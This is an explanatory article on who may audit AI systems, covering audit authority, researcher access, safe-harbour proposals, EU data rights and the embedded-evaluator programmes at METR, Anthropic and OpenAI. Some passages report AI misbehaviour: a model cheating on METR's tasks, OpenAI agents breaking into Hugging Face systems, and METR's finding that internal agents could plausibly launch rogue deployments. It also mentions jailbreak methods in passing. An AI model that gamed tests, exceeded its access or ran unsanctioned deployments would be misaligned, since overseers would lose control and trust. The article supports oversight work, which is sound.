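# Who may audit AI systems, under what authority, and whether audit access gives control

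## What is an AI audit, and what does control mean here?

An AI audit checks an AI system, or the company behind it, against stated criteria and produces a finding that others can rely on. The criteria may come from a law, a technical standard or the company's own promises. AI auditing takes its name and many of its methods from accounting. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, traces the modern auditing profession to a British law of 1844, the Joint Stock Companies Act, under which company directors had to give investors accounts that an auditor had checked. Shareholders had handed their money to professional managers they could not watch, and they wanted someone else to check the books.

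A company that trains a large AI model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) knows what data it used, which safety tests the model failed and who argued for releasing it anyway. Buyers, governments and other outsiders mostly know what the company tells them. The company could publish everything, but a full account of a model's safeguards would also help attackers get round them, and some of the other information is a trade secret or takes an expert to understand. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for these reasons that auditors should see the confidential material and publish conclusions that outsiders can trust. It adds that a company's own safety staff can come under pressure to sign off early to meet a launch date.

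Brundage runs AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits, so he is hardly neutral. But the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for leading developers, concedes that outside assessments may build confidence in safety claims "in appropriate contexts". Much of the dispute over AI auditing is about who decides which contexts are appropriate.

Suppose a company is a few weeks from releasing a new model. Its internal safety team, an evaluator it has hired, a regulator, a government testing institute and a university researcher all want to check the model first. Suppose also that, with enough coaxing, the model will talk a novice through breaking into a hospital's computer network.

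### Audits, evaluations and other checks

Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards. Mökander similarly defines it as a structured comparison of past or present behaviour with predefined standards, regulations or norms. Both definitions require criteria that exist before the audit begins.

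An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, and it doesn't need a criterion to judge the result against. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of government testing bodies called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, separates capability evaluations (how well does the model perform a task?) from propensity evaluations (how likely is it to behave in a certain way?). The hired evaluator might set the new model 200 hacking tasks and report that it completed 120. That measurement becomes a pass or a fail only when someone compares it with a criterion, such as a published promise never to release a model that gives novices serious help with hacking. An auditor would make that comparison, and would also ask whether the company ran its own hacking tests properly and what managers did when they saw the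 scores.

In a red-team exercise, people deliberately try to make a system fail. A team that gets the model to reveal the hospital instructions has proved that the failure is possible, but one that finds no failure has proved much less, since it may have run out of time or ideas.

Certification is a formal statement, from a body with recognised standing, that a product or firm meets a standard. The European Union's AI Act provides for certification in some high-risk uses of AI, such as biometric identification. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes the "notified bodies" that do this work as independent organisations, designated by member states, that examine a system's documentation and development before it goes on the market. A certificate can be based on an audit, but an audit can also end in a critical report and no certificate.

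A published disclosure is the company's own account of itself. It is usually a system card, a document that developers release with a new model to describe its properties and risks. System cards often include evaluation results, but according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they can give little detail about the methods behind them. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees laws shifting from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to demonstrate that their processes work.

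Given these distinctions, a law can require third-party audits without requiring third-party evaluations. In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require third-party audits of AI companies. Two months later NPR reported that no law obliges these companies to submit to third-party evaluations, and both statements can be true. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the largest developers, from 2028, to hire an outsider every year to audit their compliance with the act's rules on safety frameworks, the documents in which they set out how they manage catastrophic risks. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls, but the act's list of what the audit report must contain doesn't include testing a model.

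Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a similarly loose pledge at the White House that September. NPR reported that they promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". A company could keep that promise by commissioning a batch of hacking tests or by opening its files, and the public would learn quite different things from each.

### Who checks, and what they check

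In a first-party audit a company checks itself. In a second-party audit a customer checks a supplier, as when a hospital chain sends its own security staff to look over a product it is thinking of buying. A third-party auditor neither builds nor buys the system. Of the five parties in the example, the internal team is first-party and the other four are third-party, though only the hired evaluator takes the company's money. (The government tester's position is less tidy than it looks, because governments also buy AI.)

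Auditors who are more independent of a company tend to know less about its AI systems. Verma and colleagues report that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible, partly because companies rarely share the results. But the internal team has access to the training records, the staff and the unreleased model, and an independent university researcher does not.

An audit's result also depends on whether the auditor examines the model, the product or the company. The model is the trained network. The product is that model plus the software around it, including any filter that blocks dangerous requests. The company is the people and procedures that decide how to build, protect and release both. In the example, someone who tests the bare model will find the hospital instructions and call it dangerous, while someone who tests the finished product may find that the filter blocks them and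 call it safe. Neither has checked who can switch the filter off, or whether employees already use the model without it. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for this kind of mistake, treating one part as if it were the whole.

Mökander distinguishes technology-oriented audits, which examine a system's outputs, from process-oriented audits, which examine how the provider manages quality. Researchers have tended to work on one kind or the other, and Mökander complains that the two groups seldom talk to each other. American legislators are leaning towards process-oriented audits. From 2029, California's law on registering AI auditors, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), will cover audits of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law.

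### Authority, access and consequences

An AI audit raises three separate questions: who is entitled to examine the system, what they can see, and what they can do with what they find. A company that says "we gave independent experts access" hasn't said whether the experts had a right to that access, or what would have happened if they had found a serious problem.

Authority is what entitles an auditor to examine a system. It can come from a statute, a contract, a licence, or simply the freedom to test a public product. Access is what the auditor can see or use, including the model, information about it, staff to question, time and computing power. Access to the model itself ranges from black-box access, where the auditor sends inputs and reads outputs, to white-box access, where the auditor can also examine or alter the internal workings.

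The Illinois act requires a company to contract with an auditor, and the auditor's authority comes from that contract. The auditor gets broad access, covering all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit and unredacted versions of whatever the company has published under the act. But the company may require auditors to read the material on the premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying.

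The act's provisions on the consequences of an audit are much weaker. After the auditor writes a report, the company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit duty applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

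The attorney general can go to court but may see less than the auditor, who sees the most but cannot compel anything. A dangerous ability in a model is also not an offence in itself. The company has to follow its own published framework, and if that framework permits the release, a truthful auditor will have to report that the company complied.

### Five parties, one bad result

Suppose now that each of the five discovers the hospital problem.

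The internal team examines the system on its employer's instructions, which managers can widen or narrow at any time. It can fix the fault, recommend a delay or take the matter to the board, but it can stop the release only if the company's rules give it a veto. If managers break the law by hiding the finding, staff responsible for assessing such risks can report it, and from January 2027 the Illinois act will forbid the company to retaliate against them.

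The hired evaluator's rights depend on its contract, and they vary a good deal. OpenAI, for instance, sorts its outside testing into independent evaluations, reviews of OpenAI's own methods, and probing by subject experts. The evaluator can tell the company about the hospital problem, tell the public if the contract allows it, and turn down the next job. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes safety testing as dependent on companies' voluntary cooperation, so the company can also refuse to work with the evaluator.

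The regulator can demand what its statute lists. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, the EU's AI Act allows access through the interface that other software uses to send requests to the model, and through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The regulator can pursue the penalties in the statute if the company has broken a legal duty, but may have little power to act if the model is alarming and no duty has been broken.

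Government testers usually get access by agreement with the company. The two best known are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and a centre in the US Commerce Department (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in 2026). They can tell the company what they found and warn the rest of the government, which can be enough to get a problem addressed. Brundage and colleagues cite tests in which AISI and CAISI identified safety issues that developers then addressed before launch.

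The university researcher has no right to more access than the public has, so has to wait for the release and can do nothing afterwards except publish. This method is old, requires no invitation, and has had some notable successes. Mökander links it to field experiments like one from 2004, in which economists answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés and found that white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than black-sounding ones. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that AI systems for classifying faces by gender were markedly more accurate for lighter-skinned men than for darker-skinned women.

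### Three kinds of control

Control is the ability to change what another party or a system does. The word means little unless it is clear who has control and over what, and people use it for at least three relationships in arguments about auditing.

One meaning of control is the audited company's control over the audit. Developers grant access to non-public information mostly through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days to test the Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four and cut back the scope of its work. According to a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

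In 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises conducting a review. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the terms they had agreed with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour had arisen during training. OpenAI therefore had a say in the scope of a review of its own systems. That doesn't prove bad faith, since every audit has to have limits.

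Then there is the auditor's or regulator's control over the company's conduct: the power to make it delay a release, fix a fault or stop doing something. Here it helps to ask what happens if the company says no. When developers fixed the problems that AISI and CAISI had found, the testers plainly had influence. Whether they had control depends on what they could have done to a developer that ignored them, and a successful fix cannot settle that. (When a right to inspect becomes a power over the inspected is an old question in the study of auditing, well beyond AI.)

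Practical control over a model depends on having its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a usable copy and enough computing power can run the model, retrain it or remove its safeguards, even if a contract forbids it. Someone who stole the new model's weights would have practical control over that copy, but no authority to audit anything and no say in what the company does next. A regulator could fine the company heavily without having any practical control over the model.

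Auditors rarely get close to this kind of control. According to MINT Research, Andrew Trask and colleagues, who built a system for testing models under encryption, say that to their knowledge no outside evaluator has ever received a frontier model's unencrypted weights as a way of keeping test questions secret from the developer. Their statement doesn't cover weights handed over for other reasons. An auditor can also examine weights on the company's own machines without taking a copy. The Future of Life Institute reports that a draft European rule, as of April 2026, would add model weights to what the European Commission may ask to access. Access on the company's computers would let officials study the model, while a copy on the Commission's own computers would let them run it.

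## Can outsiders audit an AI system without the company's permission?

Anyone who can use an AI product can test it, and outsiders have found serious faults this way. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists many examples. Researchers bypassed chatbots' safeguards by writing in languages with little text online, or by using ordinary persuasion techniques. Others showed that customers could use a company's own retraining service to remove a model's safeguards without the company detecting it.

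Journalists and campaign groups also use other methods. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) describes how The Markup, a newsroom that investigates technology companies, studied discriminatory advertising using data that Facebook users donated from their own accounts. For another story, its reporters trained a model to predict where products would appear in Amazon's rankings.

Sometimes an auditor doesn't need access to the product. In 2016 ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, investigated COMPAS, software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its reporters used a public-records request to get the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county, then checked who had faced new charges within two years. Among those who had not, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. The software's maker,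 Northpointe, replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims were accurate, and researchers later proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, no score that predicts imperfectly can meet both standards of fairness.

ProPublica could do this without seeing the formula because public authorities held both the scores and the outcomes. No such archive exists for a chatbot, so an outsider can't see the answers other people got. Longpre and colleagues point out that a chatbot's answers, unlike most social media posts, are not public, and that people usually need an account to get any.

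### What stops them

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much of the testing safety auditors would want to do, including "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model past its safeguards. A company could close the account of anyone who tried, often with no explanation or appeal. To the group's knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, for instance, repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, who showed with a colleague that its image generator reproduced other people's work.

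Southen also co-wrote the paper, and much of its evidence comes from informal conversations among researchers who already do this work. Southen and the other co-authors admit that the sample is skewed and that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. So the paper shows that suspensions happen but can't show how often.

The rules do not seem to have loosened since. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) reports that terms typically become stricter over time, and that some now block academics from testing how models behave in sensitive uses such as police interviews. In October 2026 the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức reported in *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản* that trying to bypass a model's safeguards can put a ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude account at risk.

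That month a security researcher known as log4j lost an OpenAI account for "cyber abuse" after investigating what data a Samsung television collects. The researcher was auditing a television, but the same enforcement system applies to people who audit AI. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads*, an OpenAI engineer called such blocks largely accidental and said the company was fixing them.

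Outsiders who audit an AI system without permission also face legal risk. In the United States, a company can sue someone under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for accessing a computer system without authorisation or exceeding it, and under Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act for getting round a technical lock on copyrighted work. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how these laws apply to adversarial prompts. But when The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued for dismissal partly by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. The prospect of a similar allegation could discourage researchers with fewer resources, such as graduate students.

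As CyberScoop reports, the US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would stop bringing criminal charges over good-faith security research. Companies can still sue, and a test for racial bias or dangerous medical advice may not count as security research.

Researchers can avoid some of this by studying models whose weights anyone can download, because they don't need an account that a company could suspend. But results from a downloaded model are weak evidence about a closed product with different training and its own filters.

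### The call for a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish good-faith testing. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies for two such promises. According to ETCentric's *Researchers Call for Safe Harbor for the Evaluation of AI Tools*, more than 300 researchers, academics, artists, journalists and legal professionals soon signed a supporting open letter that called on companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google to open their systems to such testing.

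Under the first promise, the legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who followed its published rules for reporting flaws, and would waive any terms of service that blocked their work. The researchers would have to report their findings promptly, usually keep the details confidential for 90 days, and leave other people's data alone. Longpre and colleagues think it most important that the company not be the sole judge of whether researchers acted in good faith.

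The second promise, the technical safe harbour, covers account suspensions, because a company can end a project by cutting off access even if it never sues. Companies would either let universities or non-profits approve researchers or give suspended researchers a transparent appeal. The letter, as quoted in DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024), says independent reviewers would also ease "the concern of companies selecting their own evaluators".

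After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its existing protection to "academic model safety research", though the group found the scope ambiguous. Meta and Anthropic protected only traditional security work, such as finding ways into other people's accounts, and kept "final and sole discretion" over who was acting in good faith. According to a companion post, also titled *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, Cohere allowed stress tests and adversarial attacks if researchers disclosed what they found, but made no explicit legal promise.

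Those were the policies in March 2024, and a researcher planning a test now would need to read each company's current terms. Nearly a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found no major developer with comprehensive protection for outside evaluators. HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people to report security flaws, has since drafted a standard promise for AI companies, the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*. A company that adopts it agrees not to sue or report good-faith researchers, and exempts them from terms that would interfere with their research. The promise covers only the company's own systems and only research reported to the company while its programme is running.

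### A legal right to data in Europe

A safe harbour removes a threat but gives outsiders no new information. Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms and search engines, gives researchers two ways to get data from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The researchers must be studying "systemic risks" such as illegal content, harm to minors or damage to elections.

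Article 40(12) covers publicly accessible data, such as posts on a social network. Researchers at universities and non-profits can use it if they have no commercial interest, disclose their funding and can keep the data secure. They apply to the company, which decides whether to grant access.

Article 40(4) covers data that the public can't see. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, gives personalised recommendation histories and internal documents as examples. A regulator in the country where the company has its EU base vets applicants, who must belong to a research organisation. This is usually Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, by the law firm Matheson, explains that if the regulator approves an application, it sends the company a formal request for the data. The company can ask for changes and go to mediation, and the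 regulator can later withdraw the researcher's access if the conditions are no longer met.

This second route opened on 29 October 2025 and has been slow to produce results. In the first week, AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems, asked for figures on how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many stop at the AI-written summary. By 19 May 2026, national regulators had received 49 applications and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Matheson reported in the first half of 2026 that the Irish regulator had not yet sent any company a request.

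The public-data route has seen more activity, mostly because of X. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, in part for obstructing researchers. It found that X accepted only 4.7% of their requests, according to *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026). netzpolitik.org's *Digital Services Act* reports that the Commission also decided that taking more than two months over a request is an unlawful delay, and that eligible researchers may scrape public data (copy it automatically) without asking first. In February 2026 a Berlin court went further and ordered X to give data to Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit studying the run-up to Hungary's election. The court confirmed that researchers can sue where they are based, without waiting for the Commission.

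In July X agreed to let eligible researchers scrape its data, speed up its vetting and provide free access through its data interface. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, doubts that the change will last, and notes that X had not given direct access to any of the researchers in one public tracker of applications. The US government is backing a legal challenge to the fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

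The same rules will soon apply to AI companies. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and from January 2027 researchers will be able to use both routes to seek data from OpenAI. The designation rests on ChatGPT's 159.1 million EU search users, according to *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). It is unsettled how far the duties extend to conversations that involve no web search. The public-data route may also yield little, because ChatGPT answers one person at a time.

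The EU's AI Act has no equivalent route for researchers. It gives inspection powers to the Commission's AI Office, and academics can't apply to use them. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* lists researcher access among the Digital Services Act duties that "do not map neatly" onto the AI Act.

### The case against letting everyone in

Companies have difficulty telling researchers from people who mean harm. In 2026, Anthropic blocked several users whose work looked like research on biological weapons, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. One wanted help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus and study how it spreads and evades immunity. Anthropic could not determine whether the researchers' intentions were benign.

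Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbour's protection depends on conduct, so anyone who breaks the rules loses it. The users whom Anthropic blocked had hidden their locations and the purpose of their work, and would presumably not have qualified. But a judgement made afterwards does little good if the harm has already happened. For work on dangerous viruses, advance approval by a university or another trusted body looks safer, and the group offers that as an option.

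Privacy is a stronger objection to sharing data than to testing a model. Records of what people asked a chatbot could be very revealing. European rules require vetted researchers to meet security and confidentiality conditions, and the regulator can cut off their access. Companies can also use privacy as an excuse. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes platforms that, citing privacy, require researchers to delete any post the platform has removed. Researchers who comply will underestimate how much harmful material was posted.

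Outsiders can also be wrong. If a chatbot doesn't answer a request, a tester often can't tell whether the model declined, a separate filter blocked the request or the website cut off the answer. The company may also change the model before anyone repeats the test. Defenders of outside research say that better access would fix much of this, and that companies' own safety reports are often impossible to reproduce. Both points are fair, but more access would not have settled the COMPAS dispute, which was about what fairness means.

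### Which audits changed anything

Seeing less has not stopped outsiders from having an effect. Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022, plus audit work from journalism, civil society, government, law firms, consultancies and corporate reports. They call auditors "internal" if they have a contract with the company and "external" if they don't, so an evaluator that a company hires counts as internal. They also sort the academic work by its subject: products and models, datasets, or the wider "ecosystem" of people and institutions around a system. (A further group of papers is about auditing itself.)

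Only some of the audits led to visible change, and journalists had the best record. The Markup's reporting helped end the use of an algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients for liver transplants. The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil-society group, won an injunction against algorithmic welfare cuts for disabled people in Idaho. Academic papers more often only measured a bias, and any effects they had tended to appear slowly.

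Birhane and colleagues conclude that the audits with consequences usually named a particular system, demanded a particular change and reached people who could force that change. These features mattered more than the type of auditor or the timing of the audit. By contrast, the hiring-software company HireVue set the scope of an audit it commissioned of its own tools. It announced changes, including an end to facial analysis, only after a privacy group had complained to the US Federal Trade Commission.

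The comparison somewhat favors journalists. Birhane and colleagues compared hundreds of ordinary conference papers with work from two of the most prominent newsrooms in the field, and they counted press coverage, which newsrooms are good at getting, as a kind of impact. Their review is decent evidence that outsiders can succeed with little access, but weak evidence of how often they do.

An uninvited researcher can show that an AI system has a fault, and the finding counts even though the company didn't choose the researcher. But finding out whether managers knew about the fault before release requires access to the company's records. *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* (Alaphilippe, 2026) recounts that the Commission relied on evidence from civil-society groups in the X case and also demanded X's internal documents, which the groups had no power to obtain.

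## On what terms do AI companies let outside evaluators in?

AI companies give some outside evaluators access to their internal records, unreleased models and staff, but only by invitation. The evaluator's authority comes from a contract. The two sides negotiate what the evaluator will examine, how long the work will last and what the public may read afterwards.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that studies whether people could lose control of AI systems, has worked under many of these contracts. Under its earlier name, ARC Evals, it tested versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their release. When some people then took METR for an auditor, it asked them to stop and described the work as research collaborations, or informal pilots of what an audit might involve.

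METR said it had signed non-disclosure agreements, so it had neither a right nor a duty to tell outsiders what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that its findings would affect the decision to release a model. METR also said it lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. OpenAI provided several early versions of GPT-4 but not the one it released, which was better in ways that mattered to the tests. OpenAI also did not let METR fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task).

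An audit is supposed to produce findings that others can rely on, which the public can't do if the evaluator isn't free to report them. METR also worried about giving false comfort, because some people believed that it officially oversaw all the leading AI companies and would speak up about anything alarming.

### A report that needed OpenAI's approval

In June 2026 METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, then a new OpenAI model, with a note about METR's independence. METR had signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text before publication.

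METR had much better access to this model than to GPT-4. OpenAI provided the final model, another version it called "railfree", and the raw chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. OpenAI also answered questions about its internal use of AI and told METR about incidents in which the model had misbehaved.

METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that OpenAI's review was meant to check for confidential material, not to change METR's conclusions about safety. METR reports that it did not change its conclusions or tone in response. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

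That legal right mattered more than usual because METR's main measurement had not worked. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of software task (measured by how long it takes a human) that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on the tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted the cheating as success. METR didn't consider either number robust.

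METR therefore relied instead on other evidence, including test scores that OpenAI had shared. It concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. If those scores were confidential, OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing a more worrying conclusion drawn from them. Nothing in METR's account suggests that OpenAI tried. But readers can't judge how much to trust a reassuring report without knowing whether a worrying one would have been published, and here the only assurance was an informal understanding.

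### How four companies took part in one report

A month earlier, METR had published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which it produced on better terms. METR asked whether AI agents working inside the leading companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

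Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. It also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR tested the models and wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

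None of the four had the right to approve that public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication, as a courtesy, and made minor edits after reading their comments. In its main finding, METR judged that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not to make them very hard to shut down.

However, any participating company could withdraw without public disclosure until it had approved the use of its non-public information. A company could therefore read METR's private report about it and then leave. All four named companies stayed, but readers would have no way of knowing if a fifth had joined and dropped out.

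The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR disclosed a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admits this judgment was subjective. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without a specific note. So when METR says it knows of no other important redactions, readers have to trust its judgment of what is important.

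METR is unusually frank that it accepted these terms because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. It says this affected both the design of the project and smaller decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it set a "relatively high bar" for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on the main question. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

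All of these decisions favoured the companies, although any careful author would drop a claim that was both shaky and marginal. A customer or regulator choosing between developers might have wanted the comparisons that METR avoided. But stricter terms might have produced no report, since four competitors had to agree to take part. METR stands by its conclusions but states that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

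### The September promises

Short visits can leave evaluators with more material than they can read. For the six-day review of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI at first allowed researchers from METR and Redwood Research (another AI safety non-profit) only two days on site, but later invited them back twice. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the researchers had so much to review that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

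An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company for an extended period, with access to some of its internal systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that most outside evaluators had tested models through an external interface before release, but many of the risks depend on how a company uses and supervises its models internally. GovAI recommends continuous assessments, detailed published reports at least every quarter, and a clear way for evaluators to escalate problems.

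In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay that AI companies bring in outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same and promised evaluators "employee-like access". Employees can usually look up a document nobody thought to mention or ask a colleague why a test was cancelled, while evaluators who depend on a prepared list of documents can do neither and may never learn what to ask for.

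On 29 September the leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The National Law Review describes it as a one-page document with four layers of checks. Each company should have internal controls on its models and an internal team to test whether those controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls too. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

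The Accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding". It carries no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance. It doesn't define who counts as independent, set a method for the assessments or require anyone to publish the results. The signatories accepted that it may "make sense to codify these steps" in law over time.

Altman's promise was narrower than the Accord but harder to keep, because OpenAI would have to let outsiders work much as its own staff do. A company could satisfy the Accord by hiring a firm of its choice, showing it a few controls and passing a confidential report to its own directors.

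### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety teams. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside researchers.

In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without details, that it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

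Balesni's account is similar. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She replied that OpenAI had given her that access for her work, and that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it.

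OpenAI says the three safety team members it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information more than once, and that their violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company described a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific reasons. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. In an internal memo it shared with reporters, the company said it does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

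These accounts conflict, and the public evidence isn't enough to tell which is right. A company can have good legal reasons to keep the details of a dismissal private, and employees can break a confidentiality rule for reasons they consider justified. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the episode could damage later evaluations, because the staff who know most about a problem may now hesitate to discuss it with an outsider.

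The three safety researchers OpenAI fired published a letter to its leadership on 8 October. They urged the company to keep its promise on embedded evaluators and feared that it would use their dismissal to justify giving outsiders "much more limited access and scope". *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes their request for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI responded that it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

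### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Like Brundage and colleagues, it argued that outsiders should see the material it could not safely publish, then report their conclusions.

In negotiations over the terms, both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, out of concern for trade secrets, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

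Anthropic is creating three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, the biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public. The highest tier adds employee-like access, and METR is the only evaluator in it so far. (Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture.)

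METR reached the highest tier after a year of smaller projects. When it reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in October 2025, the company supplied internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. In March 2026, according to METR's list of its work, one of its staff spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents. An Anthropic employee had proposed the exercise. Small projects like these let a company learn whether it can trust an evaluator with secrets, but they also give the evaluator a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

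UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the researchers' daily work, but a bank cannot choose its regulator.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme a month later, on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research (which studies whether models secretly work against their developers), Transluce (a non-profit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that analyses what happens inside models). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord.

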